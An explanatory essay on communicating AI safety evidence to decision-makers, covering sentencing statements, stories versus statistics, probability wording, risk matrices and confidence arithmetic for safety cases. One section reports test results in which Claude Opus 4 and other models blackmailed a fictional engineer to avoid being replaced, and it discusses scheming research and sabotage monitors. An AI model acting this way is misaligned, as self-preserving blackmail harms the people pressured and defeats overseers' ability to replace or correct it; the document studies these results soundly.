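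Finally, the decision-maker can put a judgement in writing. British engineers say they "sentence" a risk when they formally decide what to do about it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 method, recommend a signed "sentencing statement" on the case as a whole. Its wording matters because a signature alone can mean very little. A 2007 UK government procedure for defence safety reports sets out three kinds of approval, none of which requires the signatory to state why the argument is convincing. Agreeing a report means accepting that it fairly represents the situation, as far as the signatory knows. Endorsing it means confirming that it meets the relevant rules and good practice. Authorising it means allowing its release and taking personal responsibility.

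For the invented monitoring system in the discussion of slides, which caught 188 of 200 sabotage attempts, a more useful statement might be:

> I have read the safety case and the reviewer's objections, but not the test records. I approve the model for tasks of up to an hour, but not for day-long tasks, because nobody has tested the monitor on those. All the attempts in the monitor test came from a weaker model. I accept that risk for one month, while the team repeats the test with the new model.

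A regulator who reads the signatory's statement a year later will know what the signatory had seen and which risk they accepted. Having to write it may also prompt the signatory to reread the safety case.

### When a machine writes the case

Bloomfield also argued in 2025 that writing a safety case can build understanding in the people who write it, and that a machine-written case may not. AI developers have good reason to take this seriously, since their own models can quickly draft a long, orderly safety case.

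In the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave found that secretaries at consultancy firms had prepared some military safety cases, and he accused the ministry's team of having "outsourced its thinking". By contrast, senior executives told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that they were surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions had been.

A model could still help find gaps in an argument, or terms that change meaning halfway through. But a long report used to be at least some evidence that people had spent time on it, and now it may not be. Directors can check whether the team has thought the case through by asking which assumption they trust least and what they have done about it, and having them answer without the document.

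## Do stories or statistics influence policymakers more?

Neither stories nor statistics consistently influence policymakers more. In a large experiment on AI policy, American legislative offices responded to stories about as often as to expert information, but in trials on other subjects stories sometimes put officials off. Most of these trials measured whether officials opened an email, clicked a link or supported a proposal, and none tested whether anyone had understood the evidence.

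### Emails about AI

In late 2021, two researchers at Purdue University and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions at random. The email contained a story, expert information or just background on the think tank, and it emphasised either technological competition or ethics. All versions invited legislators to a webinar on AI.

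*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The paper treats the two as equally effective. Emails about ethics did as well as those about competition.

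Those percentages are relative, so the absolute differences may be smaller than they sound. Suppose 3 in 100 offices responded to the background email, which is about the click rate in a similar trial on child welfare. A 34% increase would bring that to about 4 in 100, and the gap between stories and expert information would be less than 2 offices in 1,000.

The researchers also used the word "story" broadly. Their later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), gives two examples. One is the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The other is the growing competition between the United States and China, which is closer to an argument about a trend than an account of a particular case.

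Clicks also don't measure comprehension. An aide might click because the email was clear, because it was confusing, or because the arrest sounded shocking. Someone who read about Williams could conclude that facial recognition fails constantly or that it failed once, and clicks don't show which. Nor does the experiment show whether offices would have clicked less if the evidence had been weaker, which is what matters for judgement.

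The result is still useful to people who want legislators to look at AI evidence at all. But it dates from a year before ChatGPT, when AI was new to most state legislators. Offices in states that hadn't yet passed AI laws engaged more, so the same emails might get less engagement now that most legislators have heard a lot about AI. The result matters even less for a company's directors, who should read the paper they're given anyway.

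### Whose story is it?

*Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five trials in which Penn State researchers emailed fact sheets about substance use to federal and state policymakers who had shown an interest in the subject. Each trial involved between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. Only some of the emails included a personal story.

*The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers' engagement* (Long, Loria and colleagues, 2024) found that more recipients clicked on the fact sheet when senders described their own experience of substance use or their own reasons for studying it. Recipients were less likely to open the email, reply or click when senders told somebody else's story, which Long suggests may seem inauthentic. This pattern did not fully hold in the fifth trial, where emails with a story of lived experience drew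 more replies than the control whether or not the sender had written the story.

*Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* (Bochon, Dean and colleagues, 2023) describes a much smaller trial in Canada's Northwest Territories that also used other people's stories. The researchers invited 263 policymakers and advisers to a ten-minute online briefing on how policies affect women and men differently. Half the invitations included the stories of two women. Four of the 133 people sent the stories attended, compared with 10 of the 130 sent invitations without them.

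With so few attending, that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09). Fourteen people in each group had accepted the invitation, so the stories didn't put people off accepting. When the organisers phoned people who hadn't replied, they heard mostly practical reasons, such as travel, a clash of dates or the hunting season. Presenters might gain more from choosing a convenient date than from perfecting an anecdote.

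For AI, the Penn State result suggests letting the person who ran a test describe it, rather than a lobbyist or a communications team. The tester can also answer questions about the test conditions.

### Do statistics get more attention?

The child welfare trial tested two kinds of statistics that legislators often request, local figures and costs. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes emails to 6,509 state legislators about child abuse and other childhood adversity. One version gave national rates, another gave rates for the legislator's own state, and a third gave the state rates and what the problem cost that state. All legislators in a state received the same version so that colleagues couldn't compare different ones.

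Recipients opened 22.8% of the first emails that mentioned costs, compared with 18.5% of those with national figures and 14.9% of those with state figures alone. The subject line probably caused the difference, since people see it before they open an email. However, only Democrats opened the emails about costs more often. Recipients who opened those emails were no more likely than those who opened other versions to click through to the policy brief, which only about 3% did in any version. The difference in opening rates was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for similarities between legislators from the same state.

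In an earlier survey, legislators, especially Republicans, rated local data and economic evidence as extremely important. Yet Republicans opened the emails about costs no more often than the national ones, and opened those with only local figures less often. Asking officials which evidence they prefer is therefore a poor way to predict what they will read.

Purtle and colleagues justify measuring engagement by noting, correctly, that people have to engage with material before it can change their knowledge or attitudes. But a higher opening rate doesn't show that either has changed, because two words in a subject line can lead more people to open an email from which they learn nothing.

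### What officials make of a story

Other researchers have asked officials for their opinions after reading, which comes closer to a real briefing. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (2024) reports a trial with 331 elected local officials in the United States, out of 7,950 invited. Each read one of four briefs on how zoning rules could help prevent obesity: a conventional brief in plain language, a story, a brief that used visuals and comparisons to explain the risks, or a mixture of the last two. The story contrasted the daily lives of two people, one in an area zoned only for single-family houses and the other in a mixed-use area.

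The officials' ratings did not differ clearly between versions of the brief. Overall, 87% found their version easy to understand and 42% expected to use it, but nobody checked whether they had understood it.

The two groups did differ on whether the brief gave local governments a strong reason to act. Among those who read the conventional brief, 58.5% agreed that it did, compared with 31.7% of those who read the story. The officials gave seven ratings, so one might differ by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large (p = 0.004). The story's readers may have agreed less often because they recognized that two people's daily lives are weak evidence for changing a town's zoning rules.

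Stories also fell short in an experiment on childcare with 623 state legislators, although the researchers had expected the story to work best. One group read an argument for state support. Another read a story that made the same case through Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who couldn't find affordable care for their two children. A third read the argument with a shorter version of the story, and a fourth read nothing. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, concluded that stories can fail to build legislators' support and can even reduce it.

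The same team had found the opposite with the general public. A story about childcare raised support, and it did better than a plain argument among the people least inclined to agree. The results differed possibly because parents think about their own families, while legislators also have to consider budgets, trade-offs and voters. In *Storytelling for Social Change*, a guide for advocates based on the two studies, Winett and Niederdeppe warn that one communication tool doesn't fit every audience. Testing an AI briefing on members of the public may therefore not show how a minister will respond to it.

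### Adding a map to a story

An older experiment is the most useful one for AI because it tested what happens when a story comes with evidence of how common the problem is. In *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support*, Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) asked 496 state legislators about "food deserts", poor neighbourhoods without a supermarket nearby. Some read about Jason, an overweight boy in Philadelphia struggling to get healthy. Others read nearly the same text about the city's children in general. Half of each group also saw a map of food deserts across the United States, and a further group read nothing.

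The legislators who had read something then wrote down up to three thoughts. The researchers counted the counterarguments among these, such as a doubt that moving a supermarket would solve Jason's problem. All the legislators also rated several policies from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), including grants to help independent grocers sell healthy food.

| What legislators read | Counterarguments per person | Support for the grants |
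|---|---|---|
| Jason's story | 0.46 | 3.10 |
| Jason's story and the map | 0.22 | 3.35 |
| The story of the city's children | 0.19 | 3.61 |
| The story of the city's children and the map | 0.22 | 3.34 |
| Nothing | | 3.24 |

Jason's story alone drew about twice as many counterarguments as any other version, and adding the map removed the difference. The map didn't change the number of counterarguments when the story was already about many children. This supports the common advice to attach a rate to a story, since legislators apparently want to know whether a case is typical. But no version produced clearly more support for any of the policies than reading nothing.

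The study was about persuasion, where counterarguments are a failure, but they may be a good sign in a safety decision. A director who hears about one alarming incident ought to ask whether it is typical. The legislators who read only about Jason also wrote down more thoughts combining personal and environmental causes of obesity than those who saw the map too (1.13 per person against 0.73), so they may have been thinking harder about the problem.

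The map also happened to support the story, because food deserts are common. In AI, the accurate rate will often weaken the story, so a presenter who wants action has a reason to omit the rate.

### When do stories win?

Most research on this question has involved students, patients or the general public. Braddock and Dillard combined many such studies and found that stories change people's beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Shen and colleagues found that stories are slightly more effective than other messages, but only in some settings. Both results are averages, and Winett and colleagues found that the story they tested could backfire.

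Other meta-analyses compare stories directly with statistics. Zebregs and colleagues found in 2015 that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on what people intended to do. In 2020, Freling and colleagues found that stories had more influence when people were emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat or a health problem, and statistics had more when they weren't. Debates about AI catastrophe involve a severe threat, so a vivid incident could have more influence than a table of test results, even on people who would normally prefer the table.

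Presenting a story and statistics together may be better than choosing one. An earlier review by Allen and colleagues, which Niederdeppe and colleagues cite, found that the combination persuaded people more on average than either did alone.

Unfavourable evidence may also influence people more than favourable evidence. BR-UK's *How Different Types of Evidence Effect Public Policy Support* describes an experiment in which more than 300 people in the UK read evidence about unpopular policies, such as a tax on meat. Neither statistics nor anecdotes in favour of a policy changed their minds. Only an anecdote against the policy did, lowering both support for it and belief that it would work. Adding a favourable statistic weakened this effect.

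These people weren't officials, and at least one of the anecdotes was actually an argument that energy quotas would fail because rich people would pay to get around them. But the same pattern could plausibly hold for AI safeguards. One story about a failed filter could affect a board's confidence more than a hundred successful tests, and the board would need the test results to judge how common such failures are.

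### What people remember the next day

Decision-makers often vote days after a briefing, so what they remember matters. In controlled experiments, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*) gave people information as either a story about one case or a statistic about many. Statistics changed beliefs more at first, but after a day their effect had faded by 73%, compared with 32% for stories.

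Suppose a test result moves a director's estimate of a risk by 20 percentage points, and a story about a single incident moves it by 10. If both effects fade at those average rates, the test result's effect will be about 5 points the next day and the story's about 7. At these rates, a statistic's initial effect has to be about two and a half times the story's for it to still have the larger effect the next day.

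The researchers attribute this to interference. People mix up percentages because they look alike, while the details of a story set it apart from other information. A board that has just sat through 40 evaluation scores is therefore likely to remember the story about a model that threatened someone. The researchers also found that prompting people with the context of a statistic helped them recall it.

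The effects of stories may last much longer than a day. In Oschatz and Marker's meta-analysis of 14 studies, stories had an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.16 about two weeks later. These effects are small. At 0.14, someone who had received the story would be more persuaded than someone in the comparison group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

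The obvious precaution is to show directors the main figures again when they vote. This takes a few lines on the agenda and prevents them from basing the decision on whatever they remember from the previous week.

### The blackmail story

Some AI evidence is already a story when developers publish it. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system shared its values.

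Anthropic added that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. In June it published a larger study of 16 models from several developers, and ran a new version of the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail 96 times, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80 times. Anthropic also wrote that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

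Ten days after the system card came out, Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the software company AE Studio, used the story in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article, "AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control", which urged the United States to invest in aligning AI. He told readers that the emails were fictitious and gave the figure of 84%, but he didn't mention the restriction to two options. A legislator who read the article would not have learned about the condition that did most to explain the rate.

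That omission is easy to understand, because the story is much easier to repeat in conversation than the design of the test. "An AI blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced" has a villain, a victim and a motive.

### The warning from the AI Security Institute

In July 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of evidence in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. They warned that people studying scheming could repeat what they saw as the ape researchers' mistakes: attributing too many human traits to the animals, relying too heavily on anecdotes and lacking a strong theory of what they were testing.

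In the best-known ape anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed separately for the water and the bird. Nobody can tell which from the story alone. Researchers would need to know how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense, and what she did when there was a bird but no water.

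The same questions apply to a model that threatens an engineer. It may have wanted to survive, or it may have been continuing a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. In one variant of its June test, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. That counts against the model only playing along with an obvious fiction, though the beliefs a model states may not drive its behaviour.

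Single cases can still be useful despite the institute's warning. One genuine example is enough to refute a developer's claim that its model will never threaten a user, but it establishes very little about whether such threats are rare. A decision-maker should therefore ask which claim a story is meant to support or refute before deciding how much it matters.

### How to attach the numbers

A presenter can keep the blackmail story and still give a fair account of the test. This version is for a reader with half a minute:

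Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of the email at a fictional company. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately closed off the other ways of avoiding replacement. The model threatened to expose the affair in 96 of 100 runs. Anthropic has seen no such case in real use. The test shows that the model can choose blackmail under pressure, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary office.

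The story describes the condition as an event before it gives the result. If people remember stories better than statistics, they may be more likely to remember that the researchers "closed off the other ways" when it is told as an event than when it is a footnote about experimental design. Nobody seems to have tested this with officials, but describing the condition this way adds only one sentence.

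The denominator needs the most care because all 100 runs used one scenario, which is more like asking one person the same question 100 times than asking 100 people. By the usual statistical calculation, the true rate in that scenario is probably between about 90% and 98%, but that range doesn't apply to other scenarios. A careful presenter would also state how many scenarios the team tried and how it chose this one, because a result from the most dramatic of 50 scenarios is different evidence from a result from the only scenario tried.

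"No such case in real use" also omits how many conversations were checked. Finding no blackmail in a search of ten million conversations would be much more reassuring than Anthropic merely having received no complaints. If the developer can't say how many conversations it searched or how it searched them, the briefing should state that the real rate is unknown.

Reassuring stories also need to be presented with the relevant counts, though people are less likely to ask for them. Suppose a developer tells its board that the model noticed a fraudulent invoice and alerted a manager. The directors should ask how many fraudulent invoices the model processed without noticing, and how many honest suppliers it accused. If it caught only 1 of 30 fraudulent invoices, the story would have badly misled the board even though it was true.

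## Should probability and confidence be given in words, numbers or pictures?

A briefing should usually give a probability as a number with a word beside it. In experiments, readers often misunderstood probability words, and writers who wanted to persuade were more likely to choose them. However, people who estimate in numbers tend to be too certain, and a single figure for confidence in a safety case can mean almost nothing. Pictures can make a number easier to grasp, but they can also hide how little anyone knows.

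### How likely is harm, and how good is the argument?

A safety case involves two kinds of uncertainty. One is the probability of harm, such as a 1% chance each year that criminals use a model to cause more than $1 billion in losses. The other is confidence in the argument for that figure. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose forecasts of sun have been right 19 times out of 20. That 95% success rate measures the forecaster's reliability.

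Probability and confidence are easy to mix up. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly risk of an attack is 1%, and a board is 80% confident that the argument is sound. The remaining 20% is the chance that the board doesn't know the risk, not the chance of an attack. If the board's best guess in that case would be 10%, the overall probability of an attack is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. Most of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so halving the 1% would lower the total only to 2.4%, while raising confidence in the argument from 80% to 90% would lower it to 1.9%.

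A developer can also justify more confidence in a claim by stating some of the uncertainty in the claim itself. For example, "The chance of a billion-dollar attack is below 5% a year" is weaker and easier to support than "This model poses no cyber risk", which deserves little confidence. A director who hears "we're 95% confident" should therefore ask what the claim is.

Some safety cases don't discuss confidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's case contained no analysis of how critical its claims were or how much confidence they needed. It recommends that reviewers ask the developer to assess confidence in the case, or at least to list its weakest parts, ideally after the reviewers have formed their own view. The list is the better request for most boards because the developer can provide it without inventing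 a number.

### What readers make of "very likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, defines the probability words in its reports, such as "very likely" for a probability above 90%. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues showed members of the public in 24 countries sentences from the reports and asked what probabilities the authors meant. Most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham Now, and only a small minority answered above 90%.

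People generally read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than it intended. This makes the danger in a climate warning seem smaller, but it can make the danger in an AI safety case seem either smaller or larger. A director who reads that a model is "very likely" to help an attacker may not be worried enough, while one who reads that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" may be more worried than the author intended.

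Putting the numbers beside the words helped, especially for the most extreme words, where it doubled the share of people whose answers matched the IPCC's definitions. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even then only 40% of people gave matching answers. According to Budescu, this is because some readers can't fully set aside their own opinion of how likely the event is. Directors probably can't either, and they have stronger opinions about their own company than most people have about heat waves.

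The same word can also have several official meanings. US intelligence agencies use "very likely" for probabilities as low as 80%. In Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, "unlikely" covered everything below 50%. Readers can't know which meaning applies unless each document prints its scale.

A developer that wants a scale of probability words could start by finding out what its readers think the words mean. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales this way, and people understood them better than those used by the IPCC and by American and British intelligence. Budescu (2016) also advised the IPCC to let authors narrow a word's printed range when their data allow it. If "likely" normally covers 60% to 85%, an author with good data could write "likely (65%–75%)".

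*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* reports that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, whereas numbers do the opposite. This is both an advantage and a risk of using words. "There is a small chance that the filter fails" sounds like a reason to wait, and "the filter is unlikely to fail" sounds like a reason to go ahead, though both could describe a 5% chance of failure. A release team can give advice, but should put it in a separate sentence from the forecast.

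### Why persuaders prefer words

Vague words also let writers exaggerate. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, asked 145 academic social scientists to describe the results of real policy studies to 66 policymakers, mostly civil servants, in five countries. In one study, a redesigned court summons had raised the share of defendants who appeared in court by 6.2 percentage points. For each result, the scientists wrote down a number, picked a phrase such as "tiny" or "very large", and then chose which of the two they would rather send.

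Policymakers Lab's *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* summarizes an experiment in which researchers told some scientists to inform a policymaker accurately and others to persuade. The first group's bonus depended on how accurate the policymaker's estimate was, and the second group's on how high it was. Scientists told to inform chose words 12.5% of the time, compared with 41% for those told to persuade. The policymakers' estimates were also 22% higher when the scientist was trying to persuade them.

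The likely reason is that most people dislike lying. Even the scientists who were trying to persuade wrote numbers no more than 10% above the true effect three-quarters of the time. But someone who won't report 6 points as 9 may still be comfortable calling 6 points "substantial".

Thaler and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment with 1,000 members of the American public. Half of them, the senders, knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and described it to the other half, who had to estimate it. The table gives the average error in those estimates, in percentage points.

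| What the sender wanted | Error after reading a number | Error after reading words |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| A high or low estimate | 12.9 | 26.1 |

Half the receivers knew what their sender wanted. They adjusted for it only slightly, if at all, when they read a number, and not measurably when they read words. Reminding directors that the release team wants to release the model may therefore do little to protect them.

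A range can still mislead. When senders had to choose between an exact figure and a range ten points wide, those who wanted to persuade were 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range. If the true chance is 57%, "between 55 and 65 percent" is true, but its midpoint is three points too high. A range in a board paper should therefore come with a best estimate and an explanation of how the author calculated it.

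These findings don't show that AI developers exaggerate, because the researchers told people to persuade and can't say how often experts do so in ordinary work. But a developer has far more at stake in a release than the $10 bonus these scientists could earn, and it could use a word like "low" to stretch a finding without saying anything false. Policymakers Lab recommends reporting numbers alongside words, which at least makes this harder.

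### Do numbers make officials reckless?

Intelligence agencies have often resisted advice to express probabilities as numbers. In 2015, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. A common worry is that a number makes a guess look scientific, which leads decision-makers to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, compared words with numbers in a study of 407 national security officials, most of them military officers. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a raid on a compound in Syria to rescue three hostages. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the compound, while others read that there was a 65% chance. All the officials then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the operation and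 for waiting for more information.

The numbers did not make the officials more willing to act. Among 208 officials who each considered three operations, support was about the same with words as with numbers (p = 0.49). The other 199 considered only the hostage raid, and numbers lowered their average support for it from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised their support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. Members of the public who took the same test online were also more cautious with numbers.

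More caution isn't always better judgement, since hostages can die while officials wait. The scenarios had no right answer, and the researchers leave open whether numbers made people think harder about the risks or just made them reluctant to act on a number. Still, the experiment is good evidence against the fear that percentages push officials into rash decisions. AI board members are different people with different incentives, but they have no obvious reason to react the opposite way.

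Numbers did worse when officials had to produce the estimates themselves. The 208 officials also judged the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, for example that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. A randomly chosen half of the officials answered in percentages, and the rest used one of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain". The researchers scored each answer by its squared error. Giving a 90% chance to a true statement scores 0.01 and giving it to a false one scores 0.81, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

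Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse on average than those who used phrases, mainly because they were too certain. Their answers were 26 points away from 50% on average, compared with 19 for those who used phrases. Other ways of converting the phrases into numbers reduced the 14% gap to between 6% and 11%. The weakest estimators accounted for much of the gap, and there was no clear difference among the better half of the officials.

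The people who should receive numbers aren't always good at providing them, but training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that, in research with 1,894 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly improved how officials judged uncertainty. An AI developer could easily train its staff for two minutes before asking them how likely a model is to cause harm.

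### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Authors may also leave out a range for fear of looking unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, 1,484,000. One group read only the figure, a second also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third also read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

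Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust slightly, and the vague sentence lowered it by more than three times as much. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website answered questions about a real article. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to the article's unemployment figure of 3.9% had no clear effect on trust.

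A later paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that a vague statement of uncertainty damaged trust more than a range did. It advises communicators not to replace a known range with a general statement that there is "some uncertainty". This is sensible for AI as well, because "our estimate is uncertain" could mean that the true figure is 5% higher or ten times higher, and a cautious reader has to allow for both.

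But trust alone is a poor test of a format, because people should trust a number less when it is less certain. The second experiment is worrying by that standard, because showing some people a range half as wide and others a range twice as wide made no clear difference to how uncertain they thought the figure was. Readers apparently noticed the range but inferred little from its width, perhaps because few people know whether 142,000 is a lot of unemployed people.

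These readers were members of the public, reading mostly about official statistics, and a director may study a range more carefully. Even so, an author can explain in one sentence what the width of the range means for the decision: "At the low end of this range the model meets our safety threshold, but at the high end it does not."

### "90% safe" or "10% harmful"?

The same risk can also sound better or worse depending on whether the author gives the chance of harm or the chance of no harm. Barrett and colleagues cite medical research in which telling patients that they had a 90% chance of no side effects made them more likely to accept a drug. They therefore recommend giving the chance of harm.

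This is a reasonable default for a safety decision, because the board has to judge harm. But it is slanted too, and a director who hears only about failures may reject a safeguard that is better than the alternatives. Giving both numbers takes only a few more words: "The filter stopped 90 of 100 attempts and let 10 through." If the old filter let 30 through, the author should mention that too.

### Grids, matrices and curves

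A picture can show the same count. An icon array is a grid of small figures with some coloured, so 10 failures in 100 attempts appear as 10 coloured icons among 100. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) lists icon arrays among the features of good evidence communication that are supported by research. The graphic has to be accurate. In the paper's first experiment, the researchers accidentally cropped a column from one grid, leaving 45 icons instead of 50.

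Icon arrays work much better for test results than for risks of catastrophe. To show a risk of one in ten million at 1,000 icons a page, a developer would need 10,000 pages, and only one icon would be coloured.

Companies often put rare and severe risks in a risk matrix instead. Its rows are bands of likelihood, its columns are bands of severity, and its cells are coloured, usually from green to red. The EU's Code of Practice allows AI developers to express their risk estimates this way. A matrix is quick to read, but simple arithmetic shows that it can hide a lot.

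Suppose one cell of a risk matrix covers a yearly chance of 1% to 10% and a loss of $100 million to $1 billion. A risk at the bottom of both ranges has an expected loss of $1 million a year, and one at the top of both has an expected loss of $100 million, but they get the same colour. A 0.9% chance of losing $900 million falls in the row below and may get a milder colour, though its expected loss of about $8 million a year is about eight times that of the first risk. Printing the estimates inside the cells would let directors see these differences.

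A probability curve avoids the bands. It shows possible losses along the bottom, and its height shows how likely each one is. Barrett and colleagues recommend such curves partly because people find them more desirable than numbers or words, but that doesn't show that people understand them. They also acknowledge that their own analysis of cyber risk couldn't produce one. This is a serious limitation, because anyone can draw a smooth curve, and a director can't tell from its shape whether data support it.

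Showing uncertainty in a graphic can also affect how confident people are in their decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a trial of forecasting software for people who plan nurses' shifts. The planners were less confident when the display showed the forecast's uncertainty than when it didn't, although earlier studies of similar graphics had found the opposite. Adding the forecast's past performance made no clear difference.

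The planners' confidence was also unrelated to how well they did the task. That is a reason to ignore directors who say a graph made them feel more certain, unless someone has checked whether they also understood it. For the same reason, the trial does not justify hiding uncertainty from a board.

### How seven decent numbers become 17%

The numbers so far have been about events, such as an attack or a rescue. Barrett and colleagues also tried to put a number on confidence in an argument. They used the earlier cyber example, in which a developer claims it can detect a new type of attack and take its system offline within seven days. That claim rests on seven elements: evidence and a side-claim for each of the three steps, and a side-claim that there is no delay between the steps.

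They gave each of these seven elements a confidence between 0 and 1. All the values are hypothetical.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Side-claim | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer revises the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The system goes offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| There is no delay between the steps | | 0.8 | 0.80 |

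The first method is to multiply all the figures. Each row's combined figure is the figure for the evidence times the figure for the side-claim. Multiplying the combined figures gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.80, or about 0.17. Confidence in the whole claim is therefore only 17%, even though none of the seven elements was below 0.6.

The second method, the "sum of doubts", is more conservative. The doubt about each element is 1 minus the confidence in it, so the seven doubts are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. They add up to 1.5. Subtracting that from 1 gives −0.5, and since a probability can't be negative, the method gives zero. This is a lower limit, so it means only that confidence is at least zero, which is true of any claim. But a director who sees "confidence: 0%" will probably think the claim is certainly false.

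The two methods differ because multiplying assumes that the elements are independent, while adding up the doubts allows for the worst case, in which no two elements fail together and each doubt adds new ways for the argument to fail. But the elements could also tend to fail together, for example because the same overstretched team does all three jobs. In the extreme case, confidence in the argument would be as high as confidence in its weakest element, 0.6. The same seven numbers are compatible with any result from 0 to 0.6.

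To reach 95% confidence in the whole claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements, assuming they are independent and equally certain, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. Adding the doubts gives almost the same answer, since 5% divided among seven elements is about 0.7% each. With 97% confidence in each element, which most experts would consider very confident, confidence in the whole claim is only 81%.

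This is only a small part of the safety case, so a full case would need even higher values. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such confidence about a technology this new, and note that even 95% may be too low for the most dangerous systems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) takes a similar view of existential risks, concluding that the extreme confidence they require would have to come from designs that make harm less likely, combined with strong, independent layers of defence.

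### Why the 17% misleads on its own

"17% confidence" doesn't mean an 83% chance of disaster, though a director who saw only that figure might reasonably conclude that it does. The figure doesn't account for how often new types of attack happen or how much damage they do. If monitoring took two days, the claim about monitoring would be false, but the developer might still take the system offline within seven days by working faster afterwards.

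The method also penalises openness. If the developer deleted the side-claim about delays, the product would rise from 0.17 to 0.22. Deleting all four side-claims would make the argument worse but raise the product to 0.43, more than twice the original score. Barrett and colleagues note that more thorough cases tend to get lower scores, and the method lets authors adjust the result by hand to compensate. That may be fair to a thorough author, but a careless or dishonest one could also use it to raise the score.

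Another problem is that multiplying the probabilities of an argument's parts is suitable only when every part has to hold. If a developer had a main argument that a system was safe and an independent backup, each with an 80% chance of being sound, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of them was. A board shouldn't assume that the two are independent, but it also shouldn't accept a formula that ignores the backup.

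Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, say that the absolute values carry little significance and are mainly useful for comparisons. In the example, if the developer disproved the doubt about slow monitoring, and confidence in that evidence rose from 0.6 to 0.85, the total would rise from 0.17 to 0.25. If it instead disproved the doubt about staff ignoring the emergency protocol, and confidence in that evidence rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the total would reach only 0.20. So the developer should probably investigate monitoring first.

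Strictly, the developer shouldn't calculate the figure for a board while those two doubts remain open, because under the method's rules any probability attached to a claim with an unresolved doubt is meaningless. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case likewise did not assess confidence in the case, because they had found gaps in its logic and unresolved doubts.

In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence in safety cases, and only one had a positive view. They mostly objected to the inputs, because someone has to turn a mixed body of evidence into a number such as 0.6.

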